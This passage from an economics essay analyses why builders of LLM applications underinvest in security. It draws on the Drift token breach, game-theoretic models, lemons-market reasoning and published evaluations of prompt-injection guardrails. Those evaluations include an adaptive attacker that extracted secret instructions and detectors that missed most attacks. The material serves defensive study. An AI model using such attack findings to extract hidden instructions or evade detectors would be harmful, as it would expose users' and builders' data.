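The clients' losses are the clearest externality, because the clients had no say in the builder's security budget and the price of the assistant doesn't compensate them for the risk. The practice did sign a contract, so it could in principle demand a lower price for a riskier product, if it can judge the risk. That would give the builder a reason to count the practice's losses as its own. Contracts and lawsuits may return some losses to the builder afterward, but a client who has paid a false bill would first have to discover that it came from the assistant.

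The builder's own losses can also exceed the resulting loss to society. If the practice cancels its subscription and buys a rival's assistant, the builder loses revenue that the rival gains. Much of this is a transfer from society's point of view, but the prospect of losing that revenue gives the builder a reason to spend more on security. A builder might therefore spend more than its share of the direct damage would suggest, provided that customers hear about the breach and can switch to a rival.

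Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the external losses to grow as agents become more capable. They argue that the cost of having an agent do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. A firm that deploys an agent without checking its work keeps the savings, while much of the risk falls on others. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure how large those risks are today.

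### The Drift breach

An incident in August 2025 shows how losses can spread from a single vendor to its customers. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for sales, and many businesses had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores records about a company's customers. Attackers stole the OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to these accounts and used them to enter the accounts themselves.

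Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that the attackers exported large volumes of data from these accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. According to Field Effect, a security vendor, Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and shut off all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day.

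On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift's email feature, which gave them limited access to some customers' Google Workspace accounts. Google's own infrastructure was unaffected. Google advised treating the tokens for Drift's other connections as compromised too (Decipher, *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens*, 2025).

Google Threat Intelligence Group told Drift's customers to review every service they had connected to it, replace the credentials, and search the connected systems for signs of intrusion. An organization had to do much of this work even if the attackers had taken nothing from it. If 700 organizations each spent $5,000 on the work, which is a guess, the total would be $3.5 million, not counting any harm from the stolen data. Salesforce and Google also had to respond to a theft that began at another company.

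A customer could have done little to prevent this. Stronger passwords for its own staff would not have helped, because the attackers came in through a connection the customer had approved. The customer could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records, or avoided it by not using Drift.

The breach does not prove that Salesloft spent too little, since even a builder that spends the right amount in the Gordon–Loeb example has a 22% chance of a breach. The incident was also an ordinary credential theft, and reports describe stolen tokens, not prompt injection. It is relevant to LLM applications because an assistant is more useful when it can reach a customer's other systems, and every connection gives its builder another credential to protect.

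### When one firm's protection depends on another's

Drift's customers depended on a vendor's security as well as their own. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) examine how such dependence affects the incentive to protect oneself. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening its own passengers' bags protects the airline only partly, because a bag transferred from another airline could still contain a bomb.

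The same reasoning applies to two firms whose products exchange data automatically, such as the email assistant's builder and the maker of a scheduling tool. Suppose each would lose $1 million in a breach. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of a breach that starts in its own product and a 20% chance of causing a breach at its partner. A firm can remove both risks for $90,000, but it remains exposed to breaches that start with its partner. A firm that suffers both a breach of its own and one from its partner still loses only $1 million.

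The table gives the email firm's expected cost. The scheduling firm faces the same numbers in reverse.

| | Scheduling firm protects itself | Scheduling firm does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Email firm protects itself** | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| **Email firm does not** | $100,000 | $280,000 |

The $280,000 expected loss combines a 10% chance of losing $1 million through the firm's own product with a 20% chance of losing it through the partner in the remaining 90% of cases. If the scheduling firm protects itself, the email firm should too, because $90,000 is less than $100,000. If the scheduling firm doesn't, the email firm shouldn't either, because $280,000 is less than $290,000. Both firms protecting themselves and neither doing so are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its decision alone. The firms can get stuck in the second, where each expects to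 lose $190,000 more than in the first.

A more dangerous partner makes protection less attractive because the firm may still suffer the same loss through the partner. Protection that removes a 10% chance of losing $1 million is worth $100,000 if there is no other danger. But if the partner is unprotected, the firm would have lost the million anyway in a fifth of those cases, so protection is worth only $80,000.

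This depends on the assumption that a second breach does no further damage. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) also uses this assumption in an extension to firms that differ. The assumption is reasonable for an archive of private emails, since attackers can't reveal the same secret twice. It is less reasonable for payment fraud, where a second thief can take more money. If losses added up fully, protection would be worth $100,000 whatever the partner did, and both firms would buy it.

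The example has two stable outcomes only if protection costs between $80,000 and $100,000. If it costs less, each firm protects itself whatever the other does. If it costs more than $100,000, neither does, although at any price up to $280,000 both would be better off if both were protected. At $150,000, for example, joint protection would save each firm $130,000. But a firm whose partner is already protected would rather accept an expected loss of $100,000 than pay $150,000 to avoid it.

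When protection costs $90,000, the firms face a coordination problem, and one only has to convince the other that it will go first. A promise is not enough at $150,000, because each firm gains by breaking it. This second problem is a plain externality, and in this example it does more damage than the coordination problem because it arises over a range of prices nine times as wide.

The contagion risk of 20% fits the airlines better than an ordinary computer virus. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a virus has to infect one machine before it can spread to others, so the risk of contagion can't be higher than the direct risk. If both were 10%, there would be two stable outcomes only for prices between $90,000 and $100,000. A 20% risk makes sense if intruders often pass through one firm, causing it little loss, to reach something more valuable, as thieves might when they go through a vendor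 to get a customer's records.

Networks have a different disadvantage because one unprotected member can infect all the others. If a firm exchanges data with ten unprotected partners, each with a 10% chance of infecting it, it has about a 65% chance of being infected by at least one. Protecting itself is then worth only about $35,000 to the firm, compared with $100,000 if all ten partners were protected. Kunreuther and Heal show that this value falls toward zero as the number of unprotected members grows. An email assistant with many poorly secured connectors would be in a similar position if every connector could reach everything.

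Security spending can also have a negative externality. An attacker who wants any one of several similar firms will choose the easiest, so a firm that visibly improves its defenses sends the attacker to a neighbor. Firms could then spend too much as each tries to avoid being the easiest target. This is more likely when attackers pick their victims than when automated attacks try everyone. An attacker with stolen tokens that open hundreds of accounts at once has much less need to choose.

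### Weakest links and shared effort

Whether more participants make a system less secure depends on how their efforts combine, as Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his example of a city wall, if the enemy will attack at the lowest point, safety depends on the least careful builder, which is the weakest-link case. If the strength of the whole wall matters, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, which he calls total effort.

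An email assistant has elements of both. Several connectors may each have full access to the same mailbox, and an attacker needs to break only one of them. Reviewing the code of a popular open-source connector is closer to total effort, because each firm that reviews it raises the chance that somebody finds a flaw.

Suppose three firms rely on the same system. Acting alone, the first would want $10,000 of protection, the second $30,000 and the third $60,000. If reliability depends on total effort, the third firm spends $60,000. The other two then have more protection than they would have paid for, so they spend nothing. If reliability depends on the weakest link, all three spend $10,000 at most, because anything above the lowest level is wasted. A fourth firm can only raise the highest figure or lower the lowest. Varian therefore finds that systems with more participants tend to be more reliable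 when reliability depends on total effort and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link.

Participants always provide too little effort when reliability depends on their total effort. The firm that does the work considers only its own benefit, although the others benefit too, and its effort falls further below the best level as more firms join. With a weakest link, identical firms can reach the best level however many there are, because a firm that shirks gets only a less reliable system. But they may also get stuck at a lower level, as in the two-firm example. Varian shows that they avoid this if they act in turn and can see what the others have done.

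The participants in an LLM application have very different stakes in its security. The publisher of a free connector may have nothing to lose, while a builder that relies on it may have thousands of customers. The builder could then get more security by paying for the publisher's work than by spending the same amount on its own product. Varian adds that the best liability rule also differs between the two cases.

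A builder can also change which case it is in. If a calendar connector can see only when an employee is free, a careless publisher can expose little else, and the connector is no longer a weak link for the mail. Least privilege therefore limits the harm from other people's underinvestment as well as from the builder's own mistakes.

### Competition between builders

These arguments mostly suggest that builders spend too little, but they leave out competition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes it and reaches a partly different conclusion.

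Tsoy models one model provider and at least two competing firms that build on its model. One of his examples is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot makes each agency's work cheaper but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a canceled booking, and the agency pays for it through fines or a damaged reputation. Events happen in four steps:

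1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. It negotiates a fee with each firm separately.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. The firm counts these sales as a gain, but its rivals' losses partly offset that gain for the industry as a whole.

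Tsoy's formulas show how strong this can be. Write *m* for the number of firms and *γ* for how easily customers can substitute one product for another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A firm's gain from making accidents cheaper is

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*)

times the industry's gain. With five firms and *γ* = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If doubling the amount of safety training halves the avoidable accidents, each firm's product then gets about 53% more training than the level that would maximize industry profit.

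This does not mean there is too much safety for society, because customers also benefit when lower costs lead to lower prices. Once Tsoy includes their benefit, investment is excessive only if *γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* is greater than 2. That never happens with two firms, and with *γ* = 0.5 it takes at least eight. This standard still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In an extension, Tsoy finds that including this harm can raise or lower the best level of investment. More training prevents some accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper, so people use it more and suffer more of the accidents that remain.

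### Why the model provider may invest too little

Safety training by the model's provider improves every product built on the model, so it would often be the cheapest security investment. But the provider pays for the training before negotiating fees, and the firms that build on the model then keep part of the benefit. These firms would gain collectively by paying the provider to do more. Because each negotiates alone, none has a reason to pay for an improvement that its rivals will also receive.

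The shortfall can be large. Suppose the firms pay flat subscriptions, the provider captures half of the gain from each deal, and the parameter for how well the provider's training data transfer to the firms' tasks is also one half. Tsoy's formula then implies that the provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the firms find it worthwhile to add some training of their own.

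In that situation, however, the products are no less safe, because each firm adds exactly enough training to reach the level of safety it wanted, whatever the provider has done. The waste comes from five firms each paying for work that the provider could have done once.

This part of the model fits prompt injection poorly. A ten-person firm can restrict the email assistant's permissions or buy a guardrail, but it probably can't train someone else's language model to distinguish an instruction from an email. If only the provider can do some of the security work and neglects it, the firms can't make up for it, and the customer gets a less secure product.

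### Losses outside the supply chain

Tsoy assumes that the firms bear all accident costs and the provider bears none, but the division hardly matters. In an extension, Tsoy moves part of the existing costs to the provider, and everyone's investment and profit stay the same because the provider charges higher fees. A sales tax works in a similar way, since the shop that sends the money to the government can pass the cost on to somebody else.

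Whether anyone in the supply chain pays for an accident matters much more. The accountancy practice's clients are outside the chain and have no fee to renegotiate. Assume that the five competing firms pay only 30% of the avoidable accident costs, as the builder did in the Gordon–Loeb example, and that everything else in Tsoy's model stays the same. The firms then choose about 55% of the safety training that they would choose if they paid the full amount. Competition raises the level by 53%, which offsets most of this reduction but still leaves training about 16% below the level that would maximize industry profit if the industry paid for every accident.

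With eight firms instead of five, the two effects would cancel out exactly. Competition can therefore substitute for bearing the loss, at least in theory, but only through the costs that firms do bear. If a firm paid for none of the avoidable harm, making its product safer would not lower its costs or give it an advantage over its rivals.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only relatively small accidents, which become steadily rarer with more training. Deliberate attacks often don't follow this pattern. An attacker who finds an input that defeats one product can try it on every other product that uses the same model, which means many may fail together.

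In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this problem for financial institutions. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but are writing in a personal capacity. They show that if many agents share a model, adding more agents does not spread the risk of a fault in it. The shared model also attracts attackers, because the potential gain grows with the number of users while the cost of preparing an attack may not. When failures can spread between institutions, each institution underinvests in prevention in proportion to how far its own failure could reach. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative, so it does not establish how large the underinvestment is in practice.

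Suppose that 1,000 products share a model and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, about ten products are breached in a typical year, and their customers can switch to another. If all the breaches have the same cause, most years have none, but about once a century all 1,000 products are breached together. Both cases average ten breaches a year, and each builder faces the same risk. A builder may even have less to fear from the shared breach, because its customers would have no safer rival to switch to. The competitive pressure that raises spending in Tsoy's model would then be weakest for the breaches that hurt the most people at once.

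## Can buyers tell a secure application from an insecure one?

The accountancy practice might pay extra for an email assistant that protects its clients' mail, which would give the builder a reason to spend more on security. But the practice has to know which assistant is safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons", bad cars that look like good ones.

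### The market for lemons

Suppose half of the email assistants on sale are secure. Customers value a secure assistant at $100 per user per year and an insecure one at $60. A secure assistant costs its builder $85 to supply, and an insecure one costs $50. If customers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell. The builder and the customer would share a gain of $15 on each secure assistant and $10 on each insecure one.

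Customers who can't tell secure assistants from insecure ones will offer only the average value, $80. Secure builders would lose $5 on every sale, so they leave the market. Customers then realize that only insecure assistants remain, and the price falls to $60. Each secure assistant would have been worth $15 more to customers than it cost, and that gain is lost.

If quality were fixed, secure builders could stay in the market as long as at least 62.5% of the assistants were secure, because the average value would then be $85 or more. A used car's quality is more or less fixed, but a builder can change an assistant's. Even if every assistant were secure and sold for $100, any one builder could save $35 by dropping the security work without customers noticing. Every builder has the same incentive, so the price ends up at $60 wherever it starts.

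Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* applies the model to security products. Users who can't judge antivirus software may as well buy the $10 product as the $20 one, so sellers compete on price instead of quality. Better information would correct only part of the problem for the email assistant, because the $40 difference in value covers only the customer's own losses, not those of the practice's clients.

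### Why LLM security is hard to observe

Buyers can't see most of the security of ordinary software either, but test results are less stable for an LLM application. A known flaw in ordinary code is either present or fixed, and that usually stays the same until somebody changes the code.

Buyers have trouble telling whether an application is secure partly because a language model's output usually involves some randomness, so an attack that fails today may succeed tomorrow. Suppose an attack works once in 200 attempts. A buyer who tries it 50 times has a 78% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

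Attackers also learn from their failures. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that tried to make an application reveal three secrets in its instructions, rewriting its messages according to the replies it got. They tested five common defenses separately, including security rules in the instructions and a filter on incoming messages. All five leaked something within 250 attempts, but none failed completely. In longer campaigns, each leaked nearly everything after between about 390 and 2,770 attempts. Before that, there was a long run of minor leaks or none, so a tester who stopped slightly too early would have had little warning.

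A product's security can also change when the provider updates the model, even if the builder does nothing. Deep and colleagues attacked three commercial models with their normal safety settings and no added defense. Two failed completely within about 100 attempts, while the third took about 3,000 to reach its worst result. The attacks on each model came from that same model, so part of the gap may reflect weaker attacks. Still, a builder who switches models can't assume that the old test results hold.

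Buyers also cannot learn much from a clean record alone. An assistant with no known breach may be secure, or nobody may have attacked it. An attacker may also have copied email without anyone noticing, since the originals are still in the mailbox.

### When the builder doesn't know either

Sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of what they sell, but the builder of the email assistant often knows only what it spent on security, not what the spending achieved. Suppose 1% of its customers suffer a breach through the assistant each year, and the builder wants to know whether a guardrail halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need to follow about 4,700 customers with the guardrail and another 4,700 without it for a year. A ten-person firm is unlikely to have that many customers. It can run laboratory tests much more cheaply, but these show only how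 the product handles the attacks they include.

Anderson and Moore call it "even worse than a lemons market" when sellers themselves do not know how secure their products are. Buyers then have no reason to pay more for protection, and sellers have little reason to invest in it.

The prediction changes because secure builders don't know that they are the secure ones, so they no longer leave the market when they can't get a fair price. Trade can continue at an average price, but builders earn nothing extra for better security.

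The extra security may also not be worth its cost. In the example, spending $35 more produces $40 of value only if it is certain to make an insecure assistant secure. If it raises the chance that the assistant is secure by less than 87.5 percentage points, customers are better off with the cheaper product. When nobody knows whether the improvement is 90 points or 20, customers may refuse to pay for it even if they trust the builder completely.

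Some remedies for a lemons market, of which warranties are the standard example, depend on the seller knowing the quality of its product. A builder that knows its assistant is secure can cheaply promise to pay for breaches, while a builder with an insecure one can't afford to, so buyers can use the promise to judge security. A builder that doesn't know its own risk can't send that signal. A warranty may still be useful, because it gives the builder a reason to learn its risk and reduce the losses, provided that it has enough money to honor the promise.

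Other remedies create information that neither builders nor buyers had. Anderson and Moore discuss markets for vulnerabilities, in which firms pay outsiders for reports of unknown flaws. The builder of the email assistant could offer $10,000 to anyone who gets the assistant to forward a planted message. If skilled people try and fail, both the builder and its customers learn something about how hard the attack is. Certificates, audits and questionnaires could spread such information further, if what they measure predicts losses.

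A buyer can also check what the product is able to do, which is easier than checking how often an attack would succeed. If an email assistant has no permission to delete mail, an injected instruction cannot make it delete any. Least privilege and human approval are therefore easier for a builder to sell than a claim that its model resists manipulation.

### What outsiders found when they tested guardrails

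A builder choosing a guardrail is the buyer who has to judge quality. Researchers can help by running the same inputs through many guardrails and counting the attacks each one misses and the false alarms it raises on harmless inputs, such as an ordinary question from a client.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors, guardrails that screen text for injected instructions. Liu replayed the correct steps of simulated tasks to collect tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, then planted published attacks in them. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, worked at Ivo AI, whose product reviews contracts. They inserted hostile instructions into real contracts and tested eleven guardrails that anyone can download.

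The table shows the share of attacks that each of four guardrails caught when set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The figures for contracts come from Heimann and colleagues, and the rest come from Liu.

| Guardrail | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) | AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) | τ-bench (customer service) | Ivo's contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% | 5% |
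| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10% | 69% | 58% | 21% |
| Wolf Defender | 4% | 74% | 91% | 3% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% | 38% |

A builder who chose PIGuard for its 95% score would have caught almost nothing in the AgentDojo tasks. The mistake would have been easy to make, because a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison, which Liu cites, used BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against injected instructions. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

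False alarm rates varied just as much. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. One of them, the second version of ProtectAI's detector, would have interrupted 69% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Heimann and colleagues found that it flagged 61% of Ivo's clean contracts, compared with 0.6% for the first version. A builder who installed the update without testing it could have made their product nearly unusable.

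A detector that raises few false alarms on one kind of text can raise many on another. Horizon-Labs raised almost no false alarms in Liu's agent tasks but flagged 15% of Ivo's clean contracts. One flagged passage is enough to flag a whole contract, so a small error rate per passage adds up in a long document.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested defenses using only harmless inputs. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, rejected 9% of ordinary prompts but 58.5% of 113 prompts containing words common in attacks. Removing those words lowered the rate to 47.7%, so they explain only part of the difference. For ProtectAI's detector, removing the words cut false alarms from 54% to 24%. The researchers also tested language models that their makers had retrained to resist injection. When a prompt contained two harmless questions, one model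 refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

Makers' own tests can miss such problems. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested five published defenses and found them less effective than their makers had reported. The makers of two had tested mainly with a single injected instruction. Another defense, a detector, scored 0.92 out of 1 on a common summary measure but flagged 89% of the harmless inputs in the same benchmark. A different detector missed none of the standard attacks in one benchmark but 69% of them in another. When the researchers tailored attacks to that detector, it missed at least 66% in the first benchmark and all of them in the second.

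Two approaches did much better, although neither result is conclusive. Deep and colleagues' best defense was a fixed rule in ordinary code that blocked any response containing pieces of the secret instructions. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, including some runs where it was combined with other defenses. But the researchers counted a leak only if the protected text appeared word for word, which is also what the filter looked for, so the filter and the leak count would both have missed a secret revealed in altered form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of verification the paper recommends.

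Heimann and colleagues had more success with general-purpose language models than with specialized guardrails. In their cheapest arrangement that worked well, a small model screened each contract and a stronger one rechecked the ones it flagged. Together they caught 90% of the attacks that guardrails are meant to stop and raised no false alarms on Ivo's clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using the stronger model throughout. But the attacks did not adapt to the defense, and Liu warns that detection rates in such tests are therefore upper bounds.

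### Are guardrails a lemons market?

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) surveyed the market in the summer of 2024 and found 13 LLM safety products, nine of them proprietary. Only four of the proprietary sellers offered a free trial, and some had published so little that the researchers had to work from press releases. They could test seven of the 13 products.

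One product caught 84% of the attacks in a set of 500 prompts but also flagged 68% of the harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, one of the two best products overall, caught 50% or 71% of the attacks, depending on whether the researchers included the application's instructions with each prompt. Its false alarm rate rose from 6% to 14% between the two tests. Three quarters of the prompts were attacks, a much higher share than a real application receives, and the products have probably changed since then.

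In Akerlof's model, a seller who knows its product is good wants buyers to test it. Palit and Woods single out Lakera for giving them free access, and its product did well, as the model would predict. But this is only one company, and the others may have had reasons other than poor quality for not giving free access.

Other evidence fits the model less well. Sellers in a lemons market exploit knowledge that buyers lack, but PIGuard's makers published the training data that allowed Liu to explain PIGuard's high score. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested another detector on three benchmarks not used to design it, and reported that matching text patterns catches at most 35–45% of subtle injected instructions. Bad products haven't driven out good ones either, since the leading detectors in Liu's agent tests date from 2026. Many of the guardrails are also free, so a low market price can't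 be discouraging their makers.

The more convincing explanation for poor guardrails is that nobody knows enough about how well they work. Builders also notice false alarms far more easily than missed attacks, which may distort their judgment further. Customers complain when the assistant blocks a client's email, but a successful injection may leave no visible trace. A guardrail that rarely interrupts anyone can therefore keep its users happy however many attacks it misses. In a test by Heimann and colleagues, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the clean contracts, but it separated attacked contracts from their clean originals no better than chance.

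Some users may not check for false alarms. Liu started from the most downloaded detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and one of those tested flagged 99.9% of ordinary text. Downloads don't show that anyone used it in a product, though, since researchers also download detectors to study them.

### Claims that no observation can refute

If nobody can measure security well, advice to spend more on it is hard to test. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that much of this advice is impossible to refute. A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because an attack might still succeed later. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't prove nobody will ever guess it.

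Suppose a consultant tells the builder that an email assistant without a guardrail is insecure. To prove the consultant wrong, the builder would have to find a secure assistant that has no guardrail. But nobody can observe that an assistant is secure, so the builder can't disprove the claim.

The more modest claim that a guardrail improves security has a similar problem. If customers with and without one suffer the same losses, the consultant can reply that the guardrail is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, that attackers used another route, or that breaches were too rare for the difference to show up. Any of these replies may be correct, but if no result would change the consultant's mind, the claim predicts nothing about losses.

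Herley concludes that security advice can only accumulate. Each new attack is a reason to add a defense, but no observation is accepted as a reason to remove one, so mistaken advice is never dropped. A firm that is advised to buy ten defenses but can afford only two also has no systematic way to rank them. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users was most important.

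None of this shows that the advice is wrong or that builders already spend enough. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a defense should make a visible difference. The consultant could say, for example, that when the assistant reads 1,000 emails from a published set of attacks, it will forward private mail fewer than ten times with the guardrail and more than fifty times without it. Anyone with both versions could test this claim and disprove it if it is false. The builder would still have to judge how closely the published set resembles the attacks its customers will face.

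Advice about ordinary weaknesses usually passes Herley's test easily. For example, the claim that any stranger can read a certain customer database is easy to check by trying to read it. It is therefore much easier to justify spending more on adding a missing login than on adding another filter against prompt injection.

### Expert buyers and reputation

One objection is that some buyers, such as Ivo, are experts. Ivo's researchers tested eleven guardrails on the contracts its product handles, rejected all of them, and found something better. A large bank could examine an email assistant the same way before buying it.

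However, testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than the buyer gains from it. In the lemons example, a customer who can identify a secure assistant gains at most $15 per user per year, the difference between the assistant's value and its cost. For the accountancy practice with forty staff, that is $600 a year, which could hardly pay a specialist for a day. A company with 20,000 staff would gain up to $300,000, enough to pay for a serious examination.

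Small customers might rely on the tests of large ones, especially if the builder sells everybody the same product. An expert's finding that a product rarely interrupts its users may help other buyers more than a finding that it stops attacks. Liu found that detectors' rankings for false alarms were fairly similar in the two sets of agent tasks, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. For detecting attacks, the correlation was only 0.28. When Heimann and colleagues changed the subject of the attacks from service levels to confidentiality, three guardrails' results changed substantially, even though the documents were still contracts.

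Customers can use reputation without testing anything, by avoiding builders whose assistants they hear have been breached. This should work reasonably well when failures are frequent and visible, but it is slow when they are rare. Suppose secure assistants never have a visible breach and 10% of insecure ones do each year. If half of all assistants are secure, a year without a visible breach raises the probability that a given assistant is secure from 50% to only about 53%. Customers would raise their offer from $80 to about $81, still below the $85 that a secure assistant costs. The offer would pass $85 only after five years without a visible breach, which is longer than the term "prompt injection" has existed.

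If 90% of insecure assistants had a visible breach each year, buyers would raise their offer to about $96 after a single year without one. A clean record is therefore better evidence of security for a famous product that many people attack than for a small firm's assistant that few have heard of. The public contest in which 2,000 people failed to extract a secret from an email assistant was informative because everyone knew how many attempts had failed. If few people attack its product, a builder that cut its security budget today could keep its good reputation for a long time. At a 10% chance per year, the first visible breach would take ten years on average.

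## Why does shipping early pay more than securing first?

If a builder's first visible breach is likely to be years away, the builder has only a weak reason to delay a launch to prevent it. Delay costs money immediately, because the email assistant earns nothing until it is on sale, and a rival may sign up the accountancy practice first.

### The race for users

Anderson describes three features of information technology markets that reward an early start. A product is often worth more to each user as other people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce, while another copy costs very little. Customers also find it expensive to switch products. In theory, a firm's customer base is worth the total cost of all its customers switching to a rival. If switching costs $50 per user, 10,000 users are worth $500,000 to the firm.

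Anderson argues that the attitude of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational in many markets with strong network effects. Security consultants used to complain about clients who wanted only as much protection as would fit into one week and $10,000, but by his account those clients were not necessarily stupid.

Suppose two firms are about to launch competing email assistants in a market worth $1 million in profit. Securing the product takes three months. If both firms launch at the same time, they split the market equally, but if one launches three months earlier, it gets 70%. A firm that launches before securing its product expects to lose $40,000 to attacks until the security work is done. That work costs the same whenever the firm does it, so the table excludes its cost.

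| One firm's profit | Rival launches now | Rival secures first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm launches now** | $460,000 | $660,000 |
| **Firm secures first** | $300,000 | $500,000 |

Each firm earns more by launching now, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch now and earn $460,000 each, although they would have earned $500,000 each if both had waited.

A small head start is enough. Launching first pays whenever it wins more than 54% of the market, because the extra four percentage points are worth $40,000. A builder might still launch first even if it had to pay for everyone's losses. If the $40,000 is only 30% of the harm, as in the Gordon–Loeb example, the total harm is about $133,000. A builder that had to pay all of it would still launch first to win 70% of the market, but not to win 60%.

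Anderson's argument fits some LLM products better than others. An accountancy practice gains little when other practices use the same email assistant, so the network effect is weak. Each summary also requires a paid call to a language model, so serving another customer costs more than it does with ordinary software. Switching would be some trouble once staff had connected their calendars and learned the product, but probably not enough to lock the practice in for years.

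The argument is stronger for platforms, which need to attract developers as well as users. Anderson points out that compulsory security makes a platform less attractive to developers because it makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with an administrator's powers. Platform owners also have an incentive to make development easy by leaving users with the support costs.

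### Cheap patches

Fixing a program after launch can cost little per customer. If a fix costs $20,000 to write, that is $200 per customer for a builder with 100 customers and $2 for one with 10,000. A carmaker, by contrast, has to repair every car. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; revised version published in 2006) models a vendor's choice between fixing bugs before release and patching them afterward. Because the cost of a patch is largely fixed, the vendor has an incentive to release a buggier product early and repair it later, when the market is larger.

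According to *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This may be because customers keep part of the benefit of an earlier release, so the monopolist has too little reason to hurry. But in the paper's 2003 version, when two vendors compete, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts with more bugs, but the vendor also invests more in patching.

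The accountancy practice might also accept some bugs in exchange for getting its assistant three months sooner. But its clients gain little from the earlier launch and bear much of the harm if their tax returns leak.

Competition also influences how quickly vendors fix flaws. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by several vendors and found that how quickly a vendor released a patch depended both on rivals with the same flaw and on affected firms in other markets.

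Most builders of LLM applications run the product on their own or rented servers, so a single fix can reach every customer within minutes. This makes patching later even more attractive. But *Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that the vendor of a hosted service also bears a larger share of the costs of defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. This gives the hosted vendor more reason to find defects early.

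Shipping first and securing later works well for flaws the builder can correct in one place, such as a missing login or an overly broad web permission. Prompt injection has no such fix, and the more reliable defenses change what the product can do. Before launch, a builder can leave out a feature that lets the assistant read a client's question and attach a file from the archive, and nobody will miss it. Once the practice relies on that feature, the builder may have to remove it to separate strangers' text from the assistant's tools. A patch also can't retrieve stolen tax returns.

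Postponing security work can make sense, even if it will cost more later, when the product may not survive. Suppose a security measure costs $30,000 to build before launch and $150,000 to add afterward. A builder that gives its product less than a one-in-five chance of surviving expects to save money by waiting. In the meantime, its early customers and their clients carry the risk.

### How MCP got its login rules

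The Model Context Protocol shows what fixing security can involve after thousands of people have built on a design. Zhou and colleagues trace its authentication rules through the first four versions, and the project's announcements cover the fifth.

| Version | What changed for remote servers |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | The first version had no mandatory authentication. |
| March 2025 | OAuth became the mandatory framework for authentication over the web. |
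| June 2025 | Programs had to specify which server a credential was for, and servers had to check that it was meant for them. |
| November 2025 | Programs got a new preferred way to identify themselves to servers. |
| July 2026 | The rules moved closer to the way other services use OAuth. |

The protocol began as a way to connect a model to tools on the same computer, where a login is often unnecessary. Its designers may therefore have left out authentication because the original use didn't need it, rather than to ship before competitors. They also took less than five months to add a framework for it.

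By then, people were already building on the first version. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) describes how a "little open-source experiment" became the de facto standard in less than twelve months. The protocol went about half of that year without the requirement added in June 2025. Without it, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a malicious server might obtain credentials meant for another server. The same version added a page of security advice.

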